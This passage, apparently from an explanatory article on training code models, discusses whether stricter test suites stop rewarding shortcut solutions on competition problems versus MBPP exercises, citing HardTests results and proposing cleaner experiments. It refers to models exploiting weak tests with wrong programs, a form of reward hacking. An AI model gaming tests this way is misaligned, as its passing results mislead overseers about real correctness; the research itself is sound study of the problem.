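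Task difficulty probably matters too, since competition problems offer more tempting shortcuts than MBPP's short exercises, and stricter tests stop rewarding those shortcuts. But difficulty can't fully explain the results, since Zhang, Yan and colleagues saw no benefit from the HardTests method on competition problems. They had left out the problems that Qwen3-32B almost never solved, where stricter tests should help most.

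A cleaner experiment would compare two test suites that accept the same correct programs and differ only in which wrong programs they accept. On competition problems, researchers could approximate this by adding only tests that a large set of independently written correct solutions passes. For repository tasks, Rajan proposes training on repaired and unrepaired versions of the tasks with the same amount of compute, but has not yet done so.
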